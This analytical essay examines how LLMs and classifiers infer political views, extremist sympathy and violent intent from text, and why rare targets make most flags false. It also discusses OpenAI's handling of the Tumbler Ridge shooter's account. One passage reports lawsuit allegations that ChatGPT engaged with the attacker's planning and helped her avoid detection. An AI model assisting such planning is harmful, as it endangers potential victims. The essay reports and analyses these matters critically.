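If 65 per cent of people who praise a certain band vote for the same party, a program that assigns that party to every fan will be right more often than not, even if none of them has mentioned politics. In a similar example from Burnham, "What do y'all think about Biden?" expresses no view of Joe Biden, but "y'all" is more common in the American South, where people tend to think less of him. A program that only tracks which words occur together could therefore classify the question as hostile to him.

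Being a fan of the band does raise the probability that someone votes for the party, but this is statistical evidence about fans as a group. A fan who voted the other way would like the band just as much and write the same post about it. By contrast, someone who writes "I'm voting for her on Thursday" would probably have written something else if they had been voting for her opponent.

Alizadeh and colleagues created fake Twitter accounts, but the platform suspended many of them, leaving only a name and a picture visible. The models still predicted each owner's politics about as accurately as for accounts whose posts were visible. With so few accounts, the similar accuracy may be due to chance, but none of the models' answers noted the lack of evidence.

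Some users of these tools can reasonably reply that they only need prediction. A campaign deciding where to send leaflets does not need to know why a band's fans vote as they do, and a wrong guess wastes one leaflet. Lee and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the same guesses to study how a singer or a make of car becomes politically charged. They also worry about the privacy of people who never meant to reveal their politics. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025), which tests LLMs on political texts, warns that governments and others could misuse such estimates for surveillance or censorship.

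A stated opinion may also be only a correlate of a person's views. Joseph and colleagues found many people who expressed one opinion in tweets and another in a survey. But if an official acts on a statement, the author can explain it, withdraw it or show that it was a joke. The author can say little in answer to an inference such as "you write like people who support them", and the only remedy is to write differently.

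### The most accurate model may use a shortcut

Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, found that trying to solve the problem by training a model on better labels can make it more accurate but also make it depend on the wrong thing. The study used 1,265 news articles labelled left, centre or right by experts at AllSides, a company that rates media bias. GPT-4o-mini reached an F1 of 0.50 against the experts' labels. After extra training on such labels, it reached 0.72, the highest of the models compared.

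Chatterjee then had Llama 3.3 score how positively each article treated each of its topics, and used a statistical method that tries to separate the effect of this tone from the effect of the topic. Tone had no significant effect on the experts' labels, but it affected the newly trained model's labels in three of the nine groups of topics. In the 335 articles about foreign affairs and climate, for example, a change in tone from slightly negative to neutral moved the model's label about a tenth of the way from centre to left.

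In Chatterjee's interpretation, the model learned a shortcut because tone and political leaning happened to go together in the training articles, so it came to rely on tone more than the experts did. An F1 score can't reveal this, because it counts a correct label the same way however the model arrived at it.

The evidence for the shortcut is only suggestive. The effects are small, and with so few articles the study could easily have missed a similar effect in the experts' labels. The experts' estimate pointed in the same direction as the model's on foreign affairs and climate, but in the opposite direction on social issues and the Trump presidency. A model also supplied the tone scores, and nobody checked them against human readers. The texts were news articles, so the result may not carry over to posts, but the risk is plausible there because people often write angrily about policies they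 support ("about time, you useless clowns").

### Sympathy with a violent group

All of the successful inferences in these studies could be checked against something outside the text. Senators have voting records, Debate.org users stated their party, and survey respondents answered questions. There is no comparable public record of sympathy with a banned group, and people who sympathise have good reason not to tell anyone, including a researcher whose files the police might ask for. Almost no verified labels therefore exist, and developers have to use substitutes.

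One substitute is people who have publicly declared their support. Like the politicians in Cohen and Ruths's study, they talk about the subject constantly and want others to know where they stand. A classifier could score above 90 per cent on them and still do badly on everyone else, as happened with party politics. There, researchers at least had a third group that let them discover the problem.

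Another substitute is the judgement of annotators, who can often say whether a post approves of an attack. Their labels describe the stance expressed in the post. To infer the writer's attitude from them, a developer would need to know how often people who write such posts mean them. Joseph and colleagues could estimate this for vaccines because they had the writers' own answers. Without such answers, a researcher cannot correct an average for a whole population, let alone judge one person.

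Words that merely correlate with support for a group would be a particularly poor guide to who supports it. If a group recruits mainly in one region or religious community, the words that best predict support will probably include place names, prayers and local slang. Most people who use those words will not support the group, and some of its fiercest opponents will use them too, because they live in the same towns. Religion was also one of the most revealing non-political subjects in Lee and colleagues' data. A two-party test doesn't expose this problem, because everyone in it belongs to one side or the other.

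People with mixed feelings, such as those who share a group's aims but detest its methods, would also be easy to misclassify. Joseph and colleagues' expert readers hardly ever recognised when people were neutral, even on a subject as ordinary as masks.

A post that openly praises an attack can be a fair lead for an investigator even though it is not proof, because the investigator can read it, look at what came before it and ask the author about it. These studies support reporting such a post as a stated approval of violence if careful readers agree on what it states, but they do not support a sympathy score that a model builds from someone's slang, music and place of birth.

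## From violent language to an intention to act

A bus driver who has just lost his late shifts writes this in a local Facebook group:

> Cut the 11.40 and I'll burn the depot down myself.

An agency that finds the comment may want to know whether the sentence is a threat, whether the driver means it, and whether he will do it. These questions can have different answers. He may be exaggerating and still frighten the depot's manager, or he may mean it tonight and regret it by Monday.

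Recognizing a threat, establishing that its author meant it, and predicting whether he will act require different evidence. Readers can label a sentence as a threat. To learn whether the author meant it, researchers need evidence about his state of mind, such as a private message saying he was joking. To test a prediction that people will act, they have to follow those who wrote such things and record what they did. Published threat classifiers mostly learn from readers' labels, and studies that appear to test prediction have usually compared different kinds of writing.

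### What a threat detector learns

Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, fine-tuned three small open LLMs to recognise threats, so that someone could alert the police or help a person in crisis before any harm occurred. They used 915 threatening texts, 309 from a corpus of threatening language and 606 from a collection of hate speech. For comparison, they used 1,000 to 10,000 texts classed as not hateful.

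Llama-2 and Mistral did best, correctly labelling 92 to 96 per cent of the texts when the two classes were about the same size. Their F1 scores were 0.81 to 0.90 when the texts included 5,000 harmless ones. A method based on word counts scored 0.56 and 0.72 on the same texts.

The study labelled a text "threatening" if it came from one of those two sources. Annotators invented the posts in the hate-speech collection, partly to trick a classifier, so the label on those 606 texts cannot describe anyone's intention. The researchers drew the harmless texts only from material that was not hateful, so the study did not test whether the models could distinguish a threat from an insult or from "I hope he rots". A model that had only learned to recognise hatred could have scored well.

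Newer LLMs would probably do better on the same test, but they would still be scored against the same labels. Even the labels for harmful purpose in Zhang and colleagues' test came from another reading of the text, not from its author.

### Manifestos, blogs and extremist forums

Very few people commit a terrorist attack or a school shooting, and only some of them leave related writing. Researchers who want to identify the language of future attackers therefore start with the writing that survives, often manifestos by lone terrorists, and compare it with other text. They often use blogs, forum posts and Wikipedia articles for the comparison because these are plentiful.

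A classifier can distinguish a manifesto from a blog post about a new kitchen without learning anything about violence, because the manifesto is long, political and written for posterity. Words like "struggle" and "enemy" will identify the manifesto, but also a lecture on the Russian Revolution. Investigators need help with the much harder task of distinguishing an extremist who is going to attack from an equally angry one on the same forum who is not.

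van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues (2020), in *The Grievance Dictionary*, show how much the choice of comparison matters. They asked 21 specialists in threat assessment, with 16 years' experience on average, what they would look for in a text to judge whether its author would carry out a threat. The answers produced 79 categories. The researchers kept 22 that a word list could capture, including planning, weaponry, desperation and loneliness, and dropped "mentioning target" because it depends too much on the situation. Students suggested words for each category, software added related ones, and 2,318 people rated how well each word fitted. The program scores a text by the share of its words that belong to each category.

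The researchers then cut 22 lone terrorists' manifestos into 4,572 excerpts of 100 words and compared them with ordinary blog and forum posts, and separately with posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The table gives some of the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A minus sign means the manifestos scored lower.

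| Words about | Manifestos against ordinary posts | Manifestos against Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1.79 | 0.74 |
| Weapons | 1.65 | 0.16 |
| Violence | 1.50 | 0.57 |
| Murder | 1.32 | 0.14 |
| Suicide | 1.21 | −0.26 |
| Planning | 1.12 | 0.72 |

Mentions of weapons and murder do little to distinguish violent extremists from other extremists, who write about them almost as much. Words about planning distinguish the two groups better. That difference could reflect an intention to act, or it could arise because one text sets out a political programme and the other is a reply in a forum thread.

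A separate comparison raises doubts about what the categories measure. Volunteers wrote one text abusing a politician and another saying whatever came to mind. The abusive texts contained proportionally fewer words from the "hate" and "grievance" categories than the others. The words within a category were also only loosely correlated. Average internal consistency was 0.30, where 1 is perfect and questionnaires usually need 0.70. "Grievance" scored lowest, at 0.15. Van der Vegt and colleagues point out that word lists normally score lower than questionnaires, because people who have said something once seldom say it again.

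The researchers also trained a classifier using these categories and those of an older general-purpose dictionary. It distinguished manifesto excerpts from ordinary posts with 99 per cent accuracy, yet only 43 per cent of the texts it attributed to terrorists were theirs. There were about 150 ordinary posts for every excerpt, so misclassifying 1 per cent of the posts would produce more false positives than there were excerpts. When the classifier had to distinguish the excerpts from Stormfront posts, its accuracy was 96 per cent, but only 20 per cent of its attributions to terrorists were correct.

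In another test, Van der Vegt and colleagues imitated what a security agency might do, training the classifier on past terrorists and applying it to new people. They trained it on manifestos and blogs, then used it to separate 500 Stormfront posts from 500 ordinary forum posts. Accuracy fell to between 51 and 55 per cent, which is about chance. With the Grievance Dictionary alone, the classifier flagged every Stormfront post but also nine in ten of the ordinary ones. They think it had relied too heavily on a few features, such as soldier words, that separated manifestos from blogs but were little use with the new posts.

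LLMs do not need word lists, but they would be limited by the same shortage. The 4,572 excerpts come from only 22 people, about 200 each. If excerpts from one manifesto appear in both the training data and the test data, a model can score well by recognising its author's favourite subjects, and a more capable model will be better at that.

Comparing attackers with forum members also assumes that everyone on the forum is an extremist and that none of them has been violent. Researchers can seldom check either assumption, but the criminologist Ryan Scrivens and colleagues found a way. They asked a former right-wing extremist to sort people who posted on the Canadian section of Stormfront into violent and non-violent, based on what he knew of them in real life. They then compared how the two groups posted and identified several patterns.

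The evidence is still thin because the sample is small and depends on one man's knowledge of his former associates. He may have missed violence that people kept quiet about, or believed false boasts. Even perfect labels of who is violent would not identify who intends to attack, since someone who gets into fights outside bars is violent but unlikely to plan a massacre.

### Threats that people did and did not carry out

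Another approach is to collect threats and find out what their writers did next. *Perseus's Shield* (Hurt, 2025) studied 14 real threats this way, with cases in mind where the police have only the threatening text. Writers who did not go on to commit violence used more hostile language, while those who did showed more sensitivity to what Hurt calls consensus reality, roughly the picture of the world that a writer shares with other people.

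Hurt explains the pattern as two linked decisions. People first consider whether violence is desirable and feasible, and their answer then affects whether they express their thoughts as a threat. On this account, a threat may sometimes be a substitute for an attack. If the bus driver has concluded that he could never get past the depot gate, he can still enjoy frightening the manager. He therefore has a reason to make his comment as lurid as possible, whereas a man who has petrol in his garage for an attack gains nothing from doing so.

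This result matters for software because most people would expect the opposite. A detector that ranks threats by how violent their language is could put the least dangerous authors at the top. But 14 texts are too few to establish the pattern. Suppose seven of the authors had acted and seven had not, and that six of the harmless authors but only two of the violent ones were hostile in tone. If tone were unrelated to action, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

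Police work can produce the same pattern. If officers first visit the people who made the most frightening threats, the visits will stop some of them from acting. A study of threats also leaves out attackers who never made one. Hurt's finding is therefore a good reason not to treat hostile tone as a measure of danger, but it is weak evidence that a calm tone is a warning.

### When attackers reveal their plans

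Van der Vegt and colleagues got discouraging results, but they also note that people who commit violence over a grievance usually plan it to some extent and often signal it beforehand in writing. Specialists call this leakage when the attacker tells a third party, such as a friend or an online forum, rather than the intended victim. A school that ignored a pupil's written plan because classifiers perform badly would be making a terrible mistake.

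But the frequency of leakage among attackers is a forward probability, like the probability that an angry person scowls. Even if eight in ten attackers reveal something in advance, that does not show what share of the people who write such things go on to attack. Horror writers, teenagers showing off and people describing an unwanted violent thought all write sentences that resemble leakage.

Professional threat assessors treat the text as a reason to look at behaviour. Suppose two drivers wrote the same comment about the 11.40. One applies for a job with another bus company the next morning. The other photographs the depot's back gate and asks a colleague when the night watchman goes home. Nobody could tell the drivers apart from their comments alone, but almost anyone could from what they did next. Stalking a target and buying a weapon are other typical signs. Hurt chose a difficult case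 by studying texts that come without such signs.

The usual method is structured professional judgement, in which an assessor works through a set list of factors and weighs them in light of everything known about the person. An actuarial tool instead estimates risk by comparing the person with a group whose rate of offending is known. Software that scores a post by its similarity to terrorists' writing takes the actuarial approach, but nobody knows how often people who write like that offend.

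LLMs are better suited to supporting structured judgement than to producing risk scores. An assessor with 3,000 messages from one person could use a model to find every mention of a weapon, a place or a date, and then read those messages herself. The model could also find mentions of a target, which the Grievance Dictionary had to leave out. If the model flags a message wrongly, she can see the mistake when she reads it, but she can't check a risk score of 0.83 in this way.

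This doesn't prove that assessors predict violence well, because they face the same shortage of cases. Their advantage is that they can gather more evidence and respond in small steps, beginning with a conversation. An assessor who talks to the driver may find out that he was joking, or that he needs help with his rent.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

According to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, on 10 February 2026, then took her own life. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June without telling the police.

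O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then decided whether its holder had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned her but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral.

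So the software had picked out someone who later killed, and people applying a written rule decided how far to act on it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes the company's earlier public account of that rule, under which reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. Imminence is a demanding test, because a user who writes about killing people but mentions no date might never meet it. In this case, eight months passed between the ban and the attack.

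By the time of the letter, OpenAI had changed its criteria. O'Leary wrote that they now allow for users who pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, the means or the timing, which suggests that reviewers had previously looked for those details. She added that under the new protocol, the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. She dated the company's work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", so at least some of the changes probably came before the attack. The new criteria don't affect an account the company has already closed unless someone reviews it again.

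O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but found this account only after the attacker's name became public. The company promised to improve that system, set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

In April OpenAI published a fuller description of the process. Reviewers consider patterns across conversations as well as single messages. Staff investigate the more serious cases further and assess them against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts. This brings the process closer to professional threat assessment, although the staff still see mainly what the user typed. It can catch people whose chats don't include a target, a method and a date, which the older, narrower test looked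 for. But outsiders could have checked the older test's results by looking for those details, and a more flexible test is harder for them to check.

The victims, their families and the government of British Columbia have sued OpenAI. The province claims that the company should have notified the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). One complaint alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to the Canadian police (EconoTimes, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). McQue (2026), in *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection*, also reported internal warnings, citing court filings that quote the chats. OpenAI maintains that its reviewers did not identify credible and imminent planning.

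If the allegation about the two recommendations is true, people inside the company reached opposite conclusions from the same account. The problem would then be the reliability of their judgments as well as where to set the threshold. It would be useful to know how often this happens in cases that never reach a court.

The right remedy depends on why the referral was missed. Her plan may have been visible in the chats and the staff who made the decision may have misjudged it, in which case clearer criteria would help. She may have had a plan that she did not reveal to ChatGPT, in which case no reading of the chats could have found it. Or she may have formed the plan after June, so that the reviewers' judgment was correct when they made it but no longer held by February.

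*'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the chats in one lawsuit include a conversation from spring 2025 in which the Tumbler Ridge shooter revealed violent thoughts. Violent thoughts are common among people who never hurt anyone, so the conversation does not show by itself that she had a plan. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that a judge in California has ordered the release of her communications with ChatGPT. The sequence and dates of those messages may reveal more about her intent than any single quotation.

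### The accounts that led to nothing

Even a complete record of this one person would not show whether OpenAI's classifier or its threshold was valid, because that would require four numbers for all the accounts its software flagged in the same period.

| | Holder would have attacked | Holder would not have attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Staff referred the account to the police | Unknown | Unknown |
| Staff did not refer the account | At least 1 | Unknown |

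We can't tell from one missed attacker whether OpenAI's threshold for referring accounts to the police was too high, because that also depends on how many similar accounts it closed without referring them. If it had closed ten in 2025, including hers, the threshold would have been far too high, since few people would object to the police making ten visits to prevent a massacre. If it had closed 20,000, a threshold low enough to include her would also have sent the police to 19,999 other people, and officers with that many names might well have done no more than telephone her.

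For the same reason, it proves little that OpenAI's current criteria would catch her. Criteria that led OpenAI to tell the police about every user who mentioned a gun would catch her too. The company also deserves little credit for its classifier flagging her unless it can show how many harmless people the classifier flagged and how many dangerous people it missed. These numbers matter especially because attackers are so rare that even a very accurate system would mostly flag people who are not going to attack anyone.

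Hindsight makes the case harder to judge fairly, because an ambiguous joke about a school looks different after a shooting. OpenAI could reduce this problem by mixing her conversations from before the ban with those of several hundred other users its software flagged at the time, removing the names, and asking trained reviewers who do not know which are hers to rank the users by apparent risk. If they ranked her near the top, the chats contained evidence that set her apart. If they ranked her in the middle, a better threshold could have caught her only by also catching about half of the others.

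OpenAI has not published enough figures to fill in the table. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) examines a company post of 30 October that gave that total and credited the referrals with helping to disrupt violent plots. OpenAI did not give the number of conversations behind the referrals, the countries involved, a figure for any earlier quarter or the number of arrests. Without an earlier figure, outsiders cannot tell whether referrals increased, and an increase could mean either that the company had found more dangerous people or that it had lowered its threshold.

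OpenAI linked to news reports on two cases. In one, police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The man denies guilt. He spent 54 days in custody and is now free with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. A court case is a better check than a reader's opinion, but it is still hard to tell whether this referral was a success. If the man never harms the boy, that may be because the referral worked or because he was never going to.

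His lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators what the man had typed but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators lacked context they needed to interpret his words. "Now he goes into the boy's room" could be a plan, or an instruction to continue a crime story that ChatGPT had begun.

Investigators can record evidence that existed before they intervened, such as whether the person owned the weapon, had visited the place or had discussed the plan with somebody else. If police forces reported this evidence for a sample of referrals, OpenAI could estimate how many of them concerned a real plan. It would never learn how many of those plans would have ended in violence, because an intervention changes what happens next.

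OpenAI is also adding a milder response. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone appears fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, and that the company may pause the account if this happens several times. The inference is as uncertain as before, but ending a chat harms a wrongly flagged novelist much less than a police visit would, so weaker evidence can justify it.

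According to Constantin, OpenAI concedes that recognising risk involves "novel problems". It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, then another every six months. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to including the number of accounts it bans or a breakdown of referrals by country. The most useful additions would be the number of flagged accounts that staff reviewed but did not refer, and what the police found when they looked into the accounts that staff referred.

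## Rare targets and false alarms

Without OpenAI's figures, nobody outside the company can say how many of its flags are right, but simple arithmetic shows that the answer depends heavily on how rare the targets are.

### Why accurate software can be mostly wrong

Specialists in threat assessment illustrate this with a hypothetical agency that screens texts by 100 million people, 10,000 of whom will commit an attack. They suppose the software correctly labels 99 per cent of the attackers and 99 per cent of everyone else, which is far better than any existing software.

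- Attackers it flags: 99 per cent of 10,000 = 9,900
- Other people it flags: 1 per cent of 99,990,000 = 999,900
- Everyone it flags: 1,009,800

Only 9,900 of the 1,009,800 flags are correct, or 0.98 per cent, so an official who treated everyone flagged as an attacker would be wrong 101 times out of 102. A flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that someone is an attacker from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 102.

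The same calculation works for any system. Let r be the recall and π the base rate, the share of the screened population that truly has the property. The remaining quantity, q, is the false-positive rate, the share of people without the property whom the software flags anyway. Correct flags then make up r × π of everyone screened, and false ones make up q × (1 − π), so

precision = r × π / (r × π + q × (1 − π))

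Bayes' rule applies here, as in the example of the scowling office worker. The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false, but in the agency's case the first is 1 per cent and the second is 99 per cent.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranges the formula to find the likelihood ratio a system needs for at least half its flags to be right. This ratio, r / q, is how many times more likely the software is to flag someone who has the property than someone who doesn't. It must be at least (1 − π) / π, which is 99 when one person in 100 has the property and 9,999 when one in 10,000 does. Pollanen estimates that the scoring tools American courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence before trial have ratios of only 2 to 6.

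The requirement applies to human judgement as much as to neural networks, because the derivation doesn't depend on the method of flagging. Recalibrating the scores so that 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance doesn't help, because it leaves people in the same order and so separates attackers from others no better than before.

### How rare violent posts are

In *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025), Chen, Beland and colleagues asked trained coders to read 30,000 posts. The posts came from political forums on Reddit, from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with the American right, and from incels.is, a forum for "involuntarily celibate" men. At least two of the three coders judged a post violent in 243 cases, or 0.81 per cent.

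The table applies the formula to these figures, assuming the software has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and therefore a likelihood ratio of 18.

| Source | Violent posts | Precision | Likelihood ratio needed for half the flags to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler | 158 of 10,093 (1.56%) | 22% | 63 |
| incels.is | 73 of 9,936 (0.73%) | 12% | 135 |
| Reddit | 12 of 9,973 (0.12%) | 2% | 830 |
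| All three | 243 of 30,000 (0.81%) | 13% | 122 |

The software is equally good in every row, but its results are worst on Reddit, which removes violent posts and so leaves few to find. Violent posts are probably even rarer on most ordinary accounts, since the researchers chose political and extremist forums.

Chen and colleagues' own classifier, a simple word-counting program, was right about 73.6 per cent of posts in a test with equal numbers of violent and harmless ones. If it were equally accurate on both kinds, its precision would fall from 74 per cent in that test to about 2 per cent on the full collection. A current LLM would do better, but its precision would also fall sharply.

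These labels mark violent words, whether or not the writer intends violence. The coders would count "I am going to kill you" as violent even if the writer lived on the other side of the world and could never reach the target. Nobody knows what share of people who write violent posts plan to hurt somebody, but suppose it is one in a hundred. If 13 per cent of the posts a system flagged were truly violent, only 0.13 per cent of its flags, or about one in 800, would identify somebody with such a plan.

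False alarms add up when an agency flags people rather than posts. If the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless posts and its mistakes are independent, someone who has written 200 harmless posts has an 87 per cent chance of being flagged at least once.

A system that requires several suspicious signs before flagging someone can still flag many innocent people if it checks for enough signs. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks for 1,000 signs, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of showing. The chance that an innocent person shows 15 particular signs is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who shows any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million.

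### The lie detector as a precedent

The US government faced the same problem with polygraphs, or lie detectors, which several agencies used to screen their staff for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) used the example of a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people that included 10 spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which it considered better than real polygraph tests were likely to achieve.

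| | Threshold that catches most spies | Threshold that spares most innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 5% |

With the threshold that spares most innocent people, the test is right about more than 99.5 per cent of employees but misses eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everyone would be right about 99.9 per cent of employees.

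The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees. It said that if they used it anyway, a failed test should only prompt an investigation. The committee also worried that many officials seemed to believe that passing cleared someone of suspicion. A school could make the same mistake by assuming that the pupils its software never flags are all right.

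Defenders of the polygraph reasonably replied that a test people believe in can deter spies and draw out confessions even if it detects nothing, and the committee partly accepted this argument. Software that reads posts might also deter people, but they can avoid it by posting less, and those who do may include many with lawful complaints.

### Raising the threshold

An agency that gets too many false alarms can reduce them by flagging only the posts with the highest scores, but it will then miss more of the people it wants to find, as the polygraph example shows.

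The best evidence on how rarity affects the classification of posts comes from hate speech. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day on Twitter. On average across eight languages, 0.29 per cent were hateful and 0.025 per cent were both hateful and violent. No threshold gave the classifiers both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, which answered yes or no instead of giving a score, found much of the hate speech but with very low precision.

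About half the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 per cent with the highest scores. If a platform flagged that 3.2 per cent, only about one flag in 22 would be right. Many of the false alarms were insults and swearing that didn't attack anyone for belonging to a group.

A high threshold is more useful when the worst cases also look the most different from other posts, for example because they include a target, a weapon and a date. Like OpenAI's older criteria, though, it will miss people who keep those details private.

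### Screening in stages

Doctors often follow a cheap test with a better one. Mammograms flag many women who don't have cancer, and biopsies then show which of the flagged women do. A system that reads posts could likewise have a second model check each flag.

The software assumed in the earlier table would flag 219 of the 243 violent posts and 1,488 harmless ones. If a second model with the same error rates checked the flagged posts and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 197 of the violent posts and only 74 of the harmless ones. Precision would rise from 13 to 73 per cent, while recall would fall from 90 to 81 per cent.

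Independence here means that the second model is no more likely to flag a harmless post because the first one did. That is doubtful when both models analyse the same text, since both could wrongly flag "I'll murder whoever ate my lasagne" for the same reason. If the second model also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, precision would reach only 21 per cent.

LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single model 71.8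 per cent, whereas a majority vote of independent models of the same quality would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Human annotators were more independent, with four to six effective votes by the same measure.

The task was not threat detection, and several of the models are now old. But newer models' errors may not be more independent, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

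A biopsy helps because it examines tissue, which a mammogram can't do. The equivalent for a post would be new evidence, such as a conversation with the author or a check on whether he has bought petrol. For the polygraph, the National Research Council found no follow-up test, other than a full investigation, that was more accurate than the polygraph.

### Screening people already under suspicion

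If precision is low because targets are rare, an agency can raise it by screening a group in which they are less rare. The National Research Council compared the same test in two settings. Among the people who failed, 81 per cent were guilty when investigators already thought each suspect had a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, but only 0.4 per cent were guilty when the test was given to employees of whom one in 1,000 was guilty.

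This is the strongest of the replies, but it works only if the suspicion comes from something other than the software. A pupil whose friend has told a teacher about a plan is much more likely to have one than a pupil chosen at random, so a worrying post by that pupil is more likely to reflect a real plan.

Screening a smaller group does not by itself make a positive result more trustworthy. In 2002 a commission on the FBI's security proposed polygraph tests only for staff who could do the most damage, partly to reduce false positives. The National Research Council pointed out that this would produce fewer false positives but would not make any single failed test more trustworthy. Screening only visa applicants has the same limitation unless applicants are more likely than other people to be dangerous.

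Suspicion can also reflect how closely the authorities have watched someone. Pollanen models two groups in which 3 per cent of people will commit a violent offence. The police watch one group more closely, so its innocent members have more recorded "risk factors", such as past arrests. The same scoring rule catches 62 per cent of the future offenders in each group, but 64 per cent of the people it flags in the less-watched group go on to offend, compared with 11 per cent in the other. The model is deliberately simple, but an agency that has read someone's posts for years will also have more of their odd remarks on file.

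### Putting a person in the loop

With enough human reviewers, a platform can remove many false alarms. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that catching more than 80 per cent of hateful tweets would require people to read at least 10 per cent of all tweets, about 5.1 million a day in English alone. Reading 1 per cent would catch only 20 to 40 per cent of hateful tweets in most languages and countries. A large platform could afford a lot of review. Tonneau and colleagues (2026) estimated that preventing 80 per cent of people's exposure to hateful tweets in English would cost about 1.3 per cent of Twitter's annual revenue.

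Reviewers also have to be willing to disagree with the AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

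A little extra work can make people more likely to accept an AI's output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants who had to enter a correction for each figure they rejected accepted more wrong ones. People with favourable views of AI also missed more errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. A moderator who must write a paragraph to dismiss a flag, but can uphold it with one click, has a similar incentive to uphold it.

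Judging what a text means leaves more room for influence than copying a number. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people were asked to label the themes in community conversations. Those who saw an LLM's suggestions adopted so many that the overall mix of labels changed. They felt more confident but worked no faster. LLMs also appeared to perform better when tested against these labels than against labels from unaided people. An agency that judges its software by how often reviewers uphold its flags could therefore be measuring how much the reviewers defer to the software.

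Professionals may do better than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found such deference and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their usual work. Still, the radiologists' results are a reason not to rely on expertise alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the deference seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

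One remedy is to mix flagged posts with unflagged ones and have reviewers judge them before they see what the software decided. This would make their judgements more independent and reveal some of the cases the software misses, which reviewers can't find if they see only flagged posts.

### When a mostly wrong flag is acceptable

Whether low precision matters depends on what happens to the people the software flags by mistake. Let B be the good done by acting on a correct flag, H the harm done by acting on a false one, and p the precision. Acting on the flags does more good than harm if p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently if p > H / (H + B).

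Suppose a platform responds to signs of distress by showing the author a helpline number. If reaching one person in distress is worth mildly annoying 60 others, a precision of 2 per cent is enough. At that precision, the software in the Reddit example would show the number to about 46 people who didn't need it for each one who did.

An immigration agency that deported people based on flags of the same quality would deport about 46 people by mistake for each person it meant to find. In the United States, a federal court needs "clear and convincing evidence" that a defendant is dangerous to detain him on that ground before trial. Pollanen cites a survey in which federal judges put this standard at a probability of about 75 per cent. At Reddit's base rate, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 2,500 to meet that standard, while the assumed software has a ratio of 18.

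Attempts to help can also do harm. A school that responds to a flag by showing a pupil a phone number can tolerate many mistakes. If it calls the parents instead, a false alarm could reveal something the pupil had told only a friend.

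## How these systems are tested, and what the scores leave out

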